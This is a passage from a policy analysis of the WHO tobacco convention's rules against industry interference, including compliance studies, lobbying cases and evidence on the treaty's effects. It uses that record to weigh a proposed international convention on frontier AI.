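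The researchers drew on 115 interviews, mostly with officials, in Ethiopia, India and Uganda. Health officials generally accepted both norms. Officials in other ministries often accepted that there was a conflict but did not conclude that they should keep their distance from the industry. A Ugandan trade official acknowledged the conflict and added, "but you have to support the economy". An Ethiopian revenue and customs official saw a "mutual interest in preventing illegal trade" and did not consider talking to a company to be interference.

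Ethiopia, India and Uganda all had rules limiting contact with the industry, but few tools for applying them. Ethiopia and Uganda had no detailed guidance on what made a meeting necessary. India had a code of conduct, but it mostly repeated the Guidelines and applied only to officials under the health ministry. Still, an Indian state health official had found such guidance useful for telling companies that "interaction does not imply partnership". People in tobacco control regard these countries as relatively good at carrying out Article 5.3, so officials elsewhere may well have fewer tools.

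Ralston and colleagues blame this partly on how the parties wrote the Guidelines. A working group drafted them and delegates revised them under time pressure, a process better suited to agreeing on norms than to designing procedures. WHO's later advice on conflicts of interest in nutrition policy went through public consultation and testing. It gives officials a six-step procedure, but no treaty obliges governments to use it. The researchers also question the usual preference for rules that single out tobacco, because such rules can encourage other ministries to leave the subject to the health ministry.

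### The parties' own meetings

The parties also try to keep the industry out of the COP. WHO FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties* explains that states that have not joined the convention, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs can attend as observers without a vote. The COP takes Article 5.3 into account when an intergovernmental organisation applies for observer status.

The industry could also get into meetings through the public gallery. In 2014 Australia proposed that members of the public sign a declaration that they had no ties to the industry before receiving a badge, according to an email by Koddermann (2014) about the first day of that year's COP. Declarations became regular practice for the public and the media, but Corporate Accountability reports that tobacco representatives still registered as journalists to enter the 2018 meeting.

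Government delegates are harder to screen because each state chooses who represents it. In 2016 the parties did not agree on whether to refuse entry to delegates with industry ties, or even on whether to ask delegates to declare their interests. The draft for the next meeting, WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018), included a form asking whether a delegate had worked for the industry or its allies in the past five years, or had ever had professional ties with them or received their money. NGOs would have to submit declarations, but the form was voluntary for government delegates, which Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics* called a loophole.

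In 2018 the parties adopted a decision that requires each of them to declare, in any format, that it has observed Article 5.3 in choosing its delegation and "has been mindful" of the recommendations against sending industry employees or representatives of state-owned tobacco companies. Delegates do not have to list past jobs or funding. A government could send someone who left a cigarette company last year and still make the declaration truthfully, because the recommendation on employees covers only people who currently work for the industry or its allies.

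In 2024 the parties also changed their rules of procedure so that, by default, "open" sessions admit parties, other states, accredited observers and accredited media, but not the general public. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, a group of Brazilian parliamentarians and tobacco organisations could not get into the November 2025 COP in Geneva and met Brazil's ambassador to the UN in Geneva instead. Critics, many with industry funding, complained that the COP was closed and unaccountable. The complaint has some basis despite that funding, because excluding the public to stop lobbyists also makes it harder for ordinary people to see what their governments agree to.

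### The illicit-trade protocol

The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which the parties adopted in 2012 and which took until 2018 to come into force, makes some of the advice in the Guidelines binding on the states that ratify it. One of its main measures is tracking and tracing, a system of marks that lets authorities follow cigarettes through the supply chain. Four provisions deal with the industry, as Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* sets out:

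- Article 4.2 requires the greatest possible transparency about any dealings that parties have with the industry while carrying out the protocol.
- Article 8.12 forbids governments to delegate their obligations to the industry.
- Article 8.13 allows the authorities that take part in tracking and tracing to deal with the industry or its representatives only as far as strictly necessary.
- Article 8.14 lets governments make the industry pay the costs of tracking and tracing.

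The limit to strictly necessary contact, which the Guidelines only recommend, is therefore a legal duty here, though just for tracking and tracing. In 2016 the COP also urged all parties to the convention to refuse the industry's proposals for such systems and its help with them, except where contact is strictly necessary.

### A meeting about tax and an offer of money

Suppose a country that has ratified both the convention and the protocol plans to raise its tobacco tax. A cigarette maker writes to the finance ministry, asks for a private meeting, warns that a higher tax will encourage smuggling, and offers to pay for a tracking system.

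The Guidelines apply to every branch of government that can affect tobacco control. Tobacco tax affects how much people smoke, so they apply to this ministry as well as the health ministry. Any official working on the tax who owns shares in the company should already have declared and sold them.

The ministry should decline the meeting. If it needs figures on sales and prices to set the tax, it can demand them in writing. The company can put its warning about smuggling into a public consultation, where customs officers and health researchers can answer it. After the tax has passed, officials could visit the factory if they had to check that new tax stamps worked on the packing machines. They should announce the visit, publish a record of it and discuss only the stamps, even if the factory manager brings up next year's tax rate.

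The ministry should also refuse the money. The Guidelines advise against donations and joint schemes, and if the company ran the tracking system itself, the government would break the protocol's ban on delegating its obligations. The company would gain influence over data that could show whether its own cigarettes were reaching smugglers, and a standing reason to meet the ministry that sets its taxes. This would be so even if both sides want less smuggling, as customs officials might argue and the Ethiopian official did.

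The company might then offer a binding contract, since the Guidelines exempt payments under enforceable agreements. A contract would make the donation easier to defend but would not allow the company to take over the government's work.

The government can still pass a law that charges every manufacturer a fee, and then choose and run the system itself. Finland took this approach to cigarette litter. A draft law in 2021 would have let tobacco companies help organise the clean-up and inform the public. After a complaint by the campaign group ASH Finland, parliament required the companies only to pay, GGTC reports. Municipalities do the work and an independent authority decides on the costs.

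If the ministry accepts the donation anyway, the consequences depend on national law. A Ugandan court could confiscate the money, and in Botswana the company would have broken the law by offering it. Elsewhere there may be no penalty, because the convention does not provide one.

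## How far governments have obeyed the industry rules

The convention sets no penalty for breaking Article 5.3, so each government largely decides how much to do to comply. Most have done a little, often through laws they passed for other reasons.

### What governments had adopted by 2015

Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, checked compliance with the Guidelines one recommendation at a time. Parties regularly report to the COP on how they are carrying out the convention. The researchers compared these reports with national laws, codes of conduct, and databases on political donations and officials' outside interests. They could read reports from 155 of the 179 parties. They left out 10 of the 34 specific recommendations, such as those on state-owned companies, and gave each party a point for each of the other 24 it had acted on,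 even partly, by January 2015.

On average, each party had acted on about four of the recommendations (16%). In their own reports, 104 parties (67%) claimed to have taken some action. Fooks and colleagues put the number at 128, because they added 31 governments that had reported nothing despite having relevant laws and rejected a few of the 104 claims. But 106 of the 128 had acted on fewer than eight recommendations, and only eight parties had acted on more than half.

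Most of this compliance was accidental, because some general laws on corruption and political party funding happened to cover what the Guidelines recommend. For example, 61 parties to the convention restricted gifts to officials through general laws, but only three had rules aimed at gifts from tobacco companies. Similarly, 89 restricted political donations through general laws, and three had rules aimed at donations from tobacco companies. But nearly half of the 61 general gift laws did not cover the head of state, and Turkey's limit on gifts was ten times a minister's salary.

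These laws deal mainly with conflicts of interest among individual officials. Governments did much less about opposed interests, the part of the Guidelines that makes the tobacco rules unusual. In most countries, officials had neither a limit on their contact with the industry nor a duty to make it public. The share of countries with neither ranged from 59% in the Americas to 89% in Africa.

The study could understate compliance. WHO's reporting form gave little guidance, so some governments probably left out measures that counted. Only 15 of the 104 parties that the researchers emailed replied, so they would have missed many informal habits, such as a health minister always refusing to meet the industry. They could not see all of the World Bank's data on officials' conflicts of interest, and they did not review freedom of information laws or regional and local rules. But their scoring was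 generous, because a party got a full point for a partial measure, or for one it had approved but not yet put into effect. Even if they missed half of all measures, the true figure would be only about a third.

The number of governments that report taking some action has apparently not grown since then. *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 102 in 2025, although the two counts may not cover the same parties. Countries named tobacco industry interference as their main challenge in the convention's official progress report for 2025, according to BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025).

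### The interference index

GGTC, which also publishes the handbook on Article 5.3, ranks countries by tobacco industry interference every two years. The latest ranking, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), covers 100 countries, including some that are not parties, such as the United States. In each country, a campaign group answers 20 questions based on the Guidelines. The Global Tobacco Index (2025) website groups the questions under seven headings: policy development, the industry's charity work, benefits to the industry, unnecessary contact, transparency, conflicts of interest and preventive measures. Each answer gets 0 to 5 points, according to the Cancer Society (2023), the charity that scores New Zealand, so the total can reach 100. A higher score means more interference.

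For most countries, the 2025 edition covers April 2023 to March 2025. Of the 90 countries that had also taken part in 2023, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. The table lists some countries' totals and their points for policy development.

| Country | Rank | Total score | Policy development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Palau | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Botswana | 3 | 33 | 9 |
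| Netherlands | 4 (joint) | 34 | 3 |
| Uganda | 10 (joint) | 41 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 17 (joint) | 45 | 6 |
| South Korea | 45 (joint) | 57 | 2 |
| New Zealand | 53 | 61 | 13 |
| China | 78 (joint) | 73 | 20 |
| United States | 98 | 94 | 15 |

South Korea did as well as Brunei on policy development but much worse overall, so a government can keep companies from drafting its tobacco policy and still leave them many other ways to influence it. The Netherlands told WHO that it acted "within the spirit" of the Guidelines. A campaign group then took legal action, claiming that the Dutch state routinely ignored Article 5.3. By 2025 the country ranked joint fourth.

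*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* puts the United Kingdom among the countries that have done most to carry out the treaty article. But Assunta lists it with Switzerland and Uganda as a country where friendly legislators had let industry representatives into members-only areas of parliament. In February 2025, a British MP proposed making cigarette companies use biodegradable filters, an idea promoted by a filter company with links to the industry.

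Campaigners score the countries, and a bad score is useful to a group that wants stricter rules. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation support GGTC, and Assunta chaired the campaign alliance during the treaty negotiations. The campaigners' policy views also affect what they count as interference. Assunta treats a ban on e-cigarettes as resistance to the industry, so a government that allows them because it thinks they help people stop smoking could appear to have given in to lobbying.

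The scorers use only public information, which could favour secretive governments over those that disclose their meetings. Because different groups score different countries, a change in one country's score is probably more informative than a difference between two countries' scores. The 46 declines and 34 improvements are modest evidence that things got worse, and stronger evidence that they did not get much better.

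### New Zealand

New Zealand fell from 2nd place in the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, which earned it the label "most deteriorated", according to RNZ (*'Most deteriorated'*, 2025). Shields, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Aotearoa plummets from 2nd to 53rd in Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, attribute the fall partly to a new government repealing its predecessor's plans for ending smoking and cutting the tax on heated tobacco against official advice. GGTC's New Zealand summary, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), describes many connections between officials and the industry, including one between the minister responsible for tobacco policy and a lobby group that had received tobacco money. It found no tobacco donations in the political parties' records.

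Some of these are decisions about tobacco, which a government can make without help from cigarette companies even when the companies like the result. Hoek, Waa and colleagues (2025), in *Looking back and planning ahead*, found that coalition politicians defended the repeal with arguments about prohibition and illicit trade that the companies often use. This does not prove that the politicians got the arguments from the companies, since anyone who dislikes prohibition might say the same.

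A study published in August 2026 by Melissa-Jade Gregan and colleagues at the University of Auckland found only one of the Guidelines' 34 measures in real use in New Zealand, a register of meetings with the industry. Only the health ministry and the customs service kept it. In 2010 the health ministry had reported that it was examining how to carry out the Guidelines. The researchers interviewed 21 politicians, officials, political journalists and public health experts between March 2021 and May 2023, and examined 161 summaries of ministers' diaries, New Zealand's reports on the convention, and tobacco company documents, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *New Zealand* (2026).

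The politicians knew little about Article 5.3. In *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (Almeida, 2026), Gregan says they decided whether to meet the industry based on how it would look in the media. One worried about ending up on the front page but also thought that refusing to meet people would be unhealthy in a democracy. Some distinguished between a company lobbying them and a company approaching them about smuggling, though Article 5.3 makes no exception for smuggling.

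The companies took advantage of these gaps. In 2018 and 2019, Philip Morris International offered its heated tobacco products to public hospitals for trials on quitting smoking, and one hospital director said the hospital had no policy on dealing with the industry. The vaping company JUUL, in which the cigarette maker Altria held a 35% stake, made no progress with the health ministry and approached members of parliament from several parties instead.

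Health ministry officials did not respond to the researchers' interview requests, and New Zealand does not require lobbyists to disclose their work, so the study could not measure how much lobbying took place. Gregan also co-wrote the articles by Shields and Hoek, so the three are not independent. Still, the interviews took place in almost exactly the period that the 2023 index covered, so New Zealand ranked second in the world while using one of the 34 measures. Its good score must have depended mostly on who was in office, and it worsened after the government changed.

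The Cancer Society (2025) reported that the opposition Labour Party proposed a bill in May 2025 to give Article 5.3 legal effect. The society was unsure that the bill would win enough support.

### Lobbying of the EU

The EU is itself a party to the convention, and in 2026 its institutions faced new accusations of ignoring the industry rules. The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry's undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026) describes how Philip Morris International asked staff at the European Commission, the EU's executive, to help it change tobacco policies and taxes in ten countries outside the EU. The staff acted on its behalf three times. They passed its complaints about Turkey to senior EU officials and to Turkish officials, and after Mexico banned vapes and heated tobacco, the Commission listed the ban as a barrier to trade. Between September 2022 and the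 end of 2024, staff held at least six meetings with the company that the Commission did not disclose.

The European Parliament called for an investigation in May 2026. In August the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for a full list of its tobacco meetings and calls since 2023. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission "strictly follows" the convention and avoids such meetings unless they are strictly necessary. Without the unredacted documents, outsiders cannot tell how much officials did to help the company in most of the ten countries. But keeping the meetings secret is hard to defend on any reading of the Guidelines.

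The companies also lobby the Parliament. Euronews' *Hundreds of meetings, €8 million a year* (2026) indicates the scale in its title, and the Spanish version, *El poderoso 'lobby' del tabaco aumenta su influencia en Bruselas*, reports 57% more meetings with members. Some of the increase could come from members recording more of their meetings.

### The November 2025 COP

The parties met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, with more than 1,600 people registered and 160 parties represented. According to Sassmannshausen (2025), in *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, they agreed to:

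- urge governments to consider stricter rules on polluting tobacco products and stronger laws on the industry's liability
- increase domestic funding for tobacco control
- consider newer measures, such as permanently barring younger generations from buying cigarettes
- call for a ban on using or selling tobacco and nicotine products on UN premises.

The decisions on pollution and liability are not binding. Proposals on banning plastic cigarette filters and on disclosing what tobacco products contain both failed. Delegates set up an informal consultation group instead of a formal working group. The longest argument was about e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Brazil wanted parties to do more to prevent nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis put forward a text closer to the industry's view that these products help smokers. After many hours without consensus, the parties postponed the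 question to their next meeting, in Armenia in 2027.

Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation that campaigns for tobacco control, blamed "an unprecedented level of industry interference" and said the composition of the delegations was "a bit out of control". He named no delegates. Tobacco Tactics reports that before the COP, the Honduran foreign ministry met with businesses, including British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International, to coordinate the country's position, and planned to collect their contributions afterwards. A delegation with no industry members could still present a position that cigarette companies had helped to write.

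The deadlock may have causes other than interference. The parties decide such questions by consensus, and governments sincerely disagree about whether a smoker who switches to vaping counts as a success. An industry that wants delay benefits from this disagreement even if it did nothing to cause it.

The industry and its allies reply that the meetings are closed and one-sided. An Indian farmers' federation said growers had become victims of "policy decisions taken without their voice". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group aligned with the industry, held a rival conference in Geneva and accused WHO of following ideology rather than evidence. The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates, which says it has no industry ties, complained that parties use Article 5.3 to shut out independent consumers and experts.

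That last complaint deserves a better answer than the others. The article protects policy from the industry's interests, and a former smoker who likes vaping does not represent those interests just by agreeing with a company. The charge that the COP hears only one side is weaker. Saint Kitts and Nevis argued for the newer products at the meeting, and that side's refusal to give way was enough to prevent a decision. The British campaigner Clive Bates had also sent delegates a "survival guide" of seven documents arguing for the products.

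### Why the rules fail

In practice, the rules often bind only the health ministry. Fooks and colleagues found only 12 parties with formal rules against accepting the industry's help in drafting tobacco policy, and two parties whose rules explicitly covered other ministries. India has no national policy on Article 5.3, but Bhojani and colleagues studied 17 states that had adopted their own policies, nearly all issued by health departments. In nine states, mainly health officials knew that the policy existed, and in at least one state some health officials did not know about it.

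Companies then go to ministries that have different priorities. Norway's finance ministry has used the industry's information on smuggling to set taxes, despite doubts about its accuracy. Some countries even give the industry a seat on government committees. *Addressing tobacco industry influence in tobacco-growing countries* (Lencucha, Vichit-Vadakan and colleagues, 2023) describes the committee that carries out the Philippines' tobacco law. The trade ministry chairs it, and its members include the Philippine Tobacco Institute, an industry body that has sued the health ministry over tobacco control. Officials in such ministries may be doing their jobs properly, since their governments have told them to promote tobacco.

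Tobacco companies also get around the rules through parliaments. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packets by three years and copied lobbyists' text into the explanation of their bill. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted that industry lobbying had got a ban on sales to future generations removed from a new law. In April 2025, a committee of Uganda's parliament invited British American Tobacco's Ugandan subsidiary and its allies to comment on tobacco taxes, even though the country has one of the strictest laws on contact with the industry.

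Third parties also speak for the companies. In Thailand, Philip Morris International has paid for scholarships and training through tobacco farmers' associations, and many such groups have opposed tobacco taxes. The Consumer Choice Center, which has taken tobacco money, set up and funds the World Vapers' Alliance, which campaigns in the name of consumers. An official who receives a letter from farmers or consumers may not be able to tell who paid for it. Only four of the treaty parties that Fooks and colleagues studied had explicitly extended their rules on drafting to third parties.

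Governments could trace these links if they required companies and their allies to report their lobbying, but few do. Assunta counts 14 countries with a register of lobbyists. The lack of reporting also weakens the other rules, because officials can't refuse to meet a front group if they don't know it is one. In India, several of the committees meant to oversee the state policies had never met, and participants said that without monitoring they could not really judge whether the policies worked.

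Even when somebody notices a breach, little usually happens. The European Ombudsman criticised Commission staff in December 2023 for failing to disclose meetings with the tobacco industry, but undisclosed meetings continued in 2024. Nine countries have put the article into their tobacco laws, but somebody still has to bring a case, and a government has little reason to prosecute its own finance minister.

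### The evidence for premise 1

Premise 1 is that an exclusion rule lowers industry influence in practice. Low compliance does not refute this, because a rule cannot reduce influence where governments never adopted it. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compares 30 countries and finds that those with more interference have weaker tobacco policies, but this does not prove the premise either. A government that cares about smoking is likely both to pass strong laws and to avoid cigarette companies, whether or not it has an exclusion rule.

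The Indian states are a more direct test because officials there applied the rule to particular cases. Eight states reported acting on breaches, usually by sending a letter to the public body involved. In Tamil Nadu, a letter from the education department ended the industry's support for a spelling competition in government schools. Uttar Pradesh received eight to ten complaints and resolved all but two. These accounts come from officials and campaigners who support the policies, but they describe specific partnerships that ended after somebody invoked the rule.

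Participants in two of the 17 states also said that companies had turned from senior health officials to junior ones, sometimes through front groups. Fooks and colleagues warn that closing some routes does not necessarily reduce a company's influence, because the company can put more effort into the routes that remain. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of premise 1, that a rule can end visible partnerships and donations when officials know about it and somebody acts on complaints. There is much less evidence that such a rule reduces an industry's overall influence. To do that for frontier AI, a rule would probably have to cover every ministry, the parliament and the companies' allies, and few governments have accepted such a broad rule even for tobacco companies.

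## Whether the convention changed laws and smoking

A country can comply with a treaty that hasn't changed its laws or behaviour. If a country banned cigarette advertising in 1995 and joined the tobacco convention in 2005, it complied with the advertising article from the first day, but it would have had the ban anyway. A treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Treaties can also affect countries that haven't joined, for example if they copy health warnings that their neighbours adopted because of the treaty.

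A fall in smoking after 2005 does not by itself show that the treaty had an effect. Suppose adults in a country smoked an average of 2,000 cigarettes a year in 1995, 1,800 in 2005 and 1,600 in 2015. Smoking fell by 200 cigarettes in the decade before the treaty and by another 200 in the decade after, so the treaty may have made no difference. If the 2015 figure had been 1,500, either the treaty or a recession might explain the extra drop of 100. Where smoking was rising before the treaty, a slower rise could count as a success.

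The share of people who use tobacco fell from 29.3% in 2005 to 20.9% in 2022, according to *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking*. But cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so it is hard to tell how much of the later decline was due to the convention.

### The effect on laws

Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, compared the laws of 193 countries before the treaty negotiations with those in 2018 and 2019. They took most of the early data from the tobacco industry's records of smoking laws around the world. They checked whether countries that had ratified earlier were more likely to have each measure, allowing for income, the state's capacity to govern and the rules it already had.

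| Measure | Countries with it, 1997–99 | Countries with it, 2018–19 | Change in odds per year since ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of at least 75% of the price | 13% | 20% | −11% (not significant) |
| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% | +13% |
| Smoking ban in indoor offices | 7% | 45% | +13% |
| Picture warnings on packets | 0% | 58% | +17% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% | +10% (not significant) |
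| Ban on advertising in shops | 12% | 51% | +8% (not significant) |

Odds that rise 13% a year more than triple in ten years. The results for smoking bans and picture warnings were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Taxes did not follow the pattern, although researchers generally consider them the most effective measure. Even the small rise in the table may be misleading, because the first tax figure is a share of 102 countries and the second appears to be a share of all 193.

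The convention sets a deadline and a minimum size for warnings, but no tax rate. Precise duties with deadlines may therefore change laws more than general ones, though sponsorship bans spread slowly despite also having a deadline.

Governments that cared about smoking probably ratified early and would have passed some of these laws anyway. Michael Bloomberg's funding is another possible explanation. Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, began funding tobacco control around the world in 2006 and had committed more than $650 million by 2016, according to Wipfli's *The FCTC Turns 10* (2016). But much of this money went towards carrying out the convention, so the effects of the money and the treaty are hard to separate.

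The parties ordered their own assessment in 2014. Seven experts read countries' reports and published research, and interviewed officials and others in 12 countries. Puska and Daube (2018), in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, report that the group had "no doubt" that the convention had been a strong catalyst for action in numerous countries. They acknowledge that causation is hard to prove and that much progress would have happened without the treaty. They consider the interviews their strongest evidence. Interviews can reveal how a minister used the treaty to win an argument in cabinet, which a statistical study would miss. But people who work on tobacco control have reasons to speak well of a treaty that supports their work.

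The convention has also helped governments defend their laws against legal challenges. Philip Morris International challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets under an investment agreement and lost. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the convention as "of paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence. The treaty can therefore benefit a government without changing its laws, by helping it keep one it might otherwise have lost.

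Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that the convention changed some laws, especially on warnings and smoke-free places, but it does not show that the laws worked. Hiilamo and Glantz had no data on enforcement, and the study of smokers' knowledge found that their awareness of the diseases smoking causes had changed almost not at all overall in two decades, though 43 of its 46 countries were parties to the convention.

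### The effect on cigarette consumption

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether smoking fell faster after states adopted the convention in 2003. It used data on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for more than 95% of the world total. Countries could not be assigned to the treaty at random, so the study used a quasi-experimental design and estimated in two ways what would have happened without the treaty.

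The first method, an interrupted time series, extends the earlier trend and checks whether later figures depart from it. Hoffman and colleagues applied it to the yearly change in cigarettes per adult and found no significant departure worldwide. The second method forecasts smoking from each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. By 2008 adults were smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast, but this was within the model's 95% range, which extended to 364 above the forecast. The result didn't change when the researchers replaced 2003 with 1999, which they give as the start of negotiations, or with the year the treaty became binding on each country.

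The global average hid opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, the average adult in high-income countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the second method forecast, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. The first method gives less support to the high-income result, since it found a faster decline in Europe but no significant change in high-income countries as a group.

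Hoffman and colleagues suggest several explanations. The EU required new members to adopt strict tobacco rules, and rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries. Companies may also have moved their marketing to places with weaker laws, in which case the convention could have made things worse there. The study did not test these explanations.

A null result does not prove that the treaty had no effect. Governments had years to pass the laws after joining, so any effect would have built up gradually and might be small by 2015. The figures also leave out loose tobacco. They do not distinguish people who quit from people who smoke a little less, though quitting does much more for health.

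### Whether the measures work where governments adopt them

Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017) asked a different question in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures* and got a more encouraging result. They counted how many of five measures (taxes, smoke-free places, packet warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting) each of 126 countries had implemented at the highest level in 2007 and 2014. They then compared the change in that number with the change in the share of people who smoked between 2005 and 2015.

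On average, smoking fell from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each extra measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after the researchers allowed for region, income and whether the country was a party. The measures may not have caused these further falls, because a country where smoking is already becoming unpopular may find it easier to pass strict laws. The study and the assessment are also not independent. Three of the study's seven authors worked at WHO, and three others helped write the evidence review for the parties' expert group, Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues' *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (2018).

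Gravely and colleagues explain that a treaty must first make governments more likely to adopt a measure, and the measure must then reduce smoking. Their main result concerns the second stage, where measures seemed to work about as well in countries outside the convention. Parties adopted more measures than non-parties, but only ten of the study's 126 countries were non-parties, so that comparison is weak. Hoffman and colleagues tested both stages at once, so their result is compatible with the measures working but too few governments adopting them. By 2014, 51 of the 126 countries had none of the five measures at the highest level, and only one had all five.

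A rough calculation from Gravely and colleagues' figures shows that the combined effect could be small. The number of measures at the highest level rose from 31 to 131, an increase of about 0.8 per country. At 0.94 points each, the added measures would account for about 0.75 points of the average fall of 2.55. So even if the convention caused all of these changes, they would explain less than a third of the decline. The calculation leaves out weaker laws, which may also have helped, but an effect of this size would be easy to miss in worldwide consumption figures.

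The evidence on whether the convention changed laws is more relevant to frontier AI than the evidence on whether it reduced smoking. Tobacco laws have to change the habits of about a billion smokers, many of them addicted, while a law on frontier AI would have to change the conduct of a small number of developers. A weak effect on smoking is therefore poor evidence of how well AI laws would work once governments had passed them.

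### A newer study that found an effect

Hoffman and colleagues' findings conflict with those in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024). This disagreement is harder to explain because both studies tested whether the treaty changed the trend. Paraje and colleagues compared the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. They looked at smokers under 25, who respond most to higher prices, and at how many people aged 45 to 59 had quit.

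Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million (15.5%) fewer young smokers than projected from the earlier trend, and 2 million more people had quit. In the 23 countries that had also raised tobacco taxes substantially, the share of young people who smoked was about 22% below the projection, compared with 7% elsewhere. This difference may not be due to the taxes, because governments that raise them may be stricter in other ways.

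Paraje and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues for choosing 2003, when only five countries had ratified, and for relying on trends going back to 1970. The first criticism is weak because Hoffman's team repeated their analysis with each country's own date. The second is reasonable because smoking in the 1970s may be a poor guide to what would have happened after 2005 without the convention.

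But the newer study's smoking figures come from a model that fills gaps between surveys with smooth estimates, which can hide or shift the sudden changes this kind of test is meant to detect. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*, which describes the data behind the earlier study, calls such modelled figures inappropriate for this purpose. Paraje and colleagues got similar results from 65 countries with more surveys, which gives some support, but the figures for those countries are smoothed too. Their headline figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.4 million to 47.6 million fewer young smokers.

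The two studies also disagree about where the treaty helped. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement among young people in low-income countries, while in high-income countries the decline in young people's smoking slowed. The difference in age groups may explain some of the disagreement. Europe was ahead early on in the consumption figures but has not led since. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* gives a forecast that smoking there would fall by 17% between 2010 and 2025, short of WHO's 30% target.

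China did badly in both studies. Smoking among its young people rose from 10.7% at ratification to 13.1% ten years later, and state-owned companies make most of its cigarettes. But China does not explain why the studies disagree, because Hoffman and colleagues found no global effect even when they excluded China. The convention may have reduced smoking among young people, but the evidence is too weak to say so confidently.

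### Treaties in general and the role of enforcement

Most treaties have a weak record by this kind of test. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a 2022 review of 224 studies that they conducted with colleagues. The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with increases in child labour, while the main postwar trade agreement was associated with reductions.

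Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to improve results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expelling a state from a treaty's bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies did worse than those negotiated through economic organisations, and there were signs that larger negotiations produced weaker effects. The tobacco convention came out of a large negotiation at a UN agency and has no penalties.

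The summary's title overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman say that some of the treaties have had too little rigorous study to show whether they worked. The finding on enforcement may also partly reflect which treaties include it, because states more readily accept penalties for failing to do things they already intend to do. But the finding is unlikely to be a chance result of searching through the data, since the researchers' published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the comparisons to make.

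Countries that wanted to join the EU had to adopt the tobacco rules or risk staying out, which is a stronger incentive than anything in the tobacco convention. This is a reason for an AI convention to copy the tobacco convention's duties but add penalties.

### The separate effect of Article 5.3

No study appears to have separated the effect of Article 5.3 from that of the rest of the convention. The closest attempt is *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, which compares 30 countries. Countries with 10 more points on the interference index scored about 0.9 points lower on a 29-point scale of tobacco policies, and their daily smoking rates were 1.7 percentage points higher.

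The timing makes it difficult to treat interference as the cause. The index covered 2017 and 2018, and the policy and smoking figures date from 2018 and 2019. Most of those smokers had probably started years earlier, so recent meetings between officials and companies cannot explain why they smoked. The link with smoking held only for men, and interference had no significant link with taxes or smoke-free laws, which companies have fought hard. The study also measured interference rather than rules, and rules contributed little to New Zealand's good score in 2023.

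Other evidence is descriptive. Bialous (2019), in *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry’s behaviour*, a commentary based on a review for the parties, calls Article 5.3 a "significant and effective measure". Bialous supports this with examples: campaigners and journalists now expose front groups faster, and in 2017 the UN Global Compact, a UN scheme for responsible business, stopped listing tobacco companies as socially responsible. Bialous also reports that companies kept their old tactics and used some, particularly lawsuits, more than before. The parties' expert group heard in many countries that the article had helped to restrain the industry, and recommended stronger adherence to it as the highest priority. That recommendation may be right, but it is a judgement based on interviews, not on measured effects.

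Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the article's effect from a government's general attitude to smoking, but the Indian states with their own policies might offer a better test. If the states adopted these policies at different times, researchers could check whether industry partnerships, donations and changes to draft rules declined more in a state after it adopted its policy than in states that did not yet have one.

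## Whether a framework followed by protocols would be specific and fast enough

The tobacco convention seems to have changed laws most where its duties were precise. A framework convention usually leaves precise duties to later protocols, so premise 2 depends on how soon those protocols, or a substitute for them, would be in place.

### The case for a framework convention on AI

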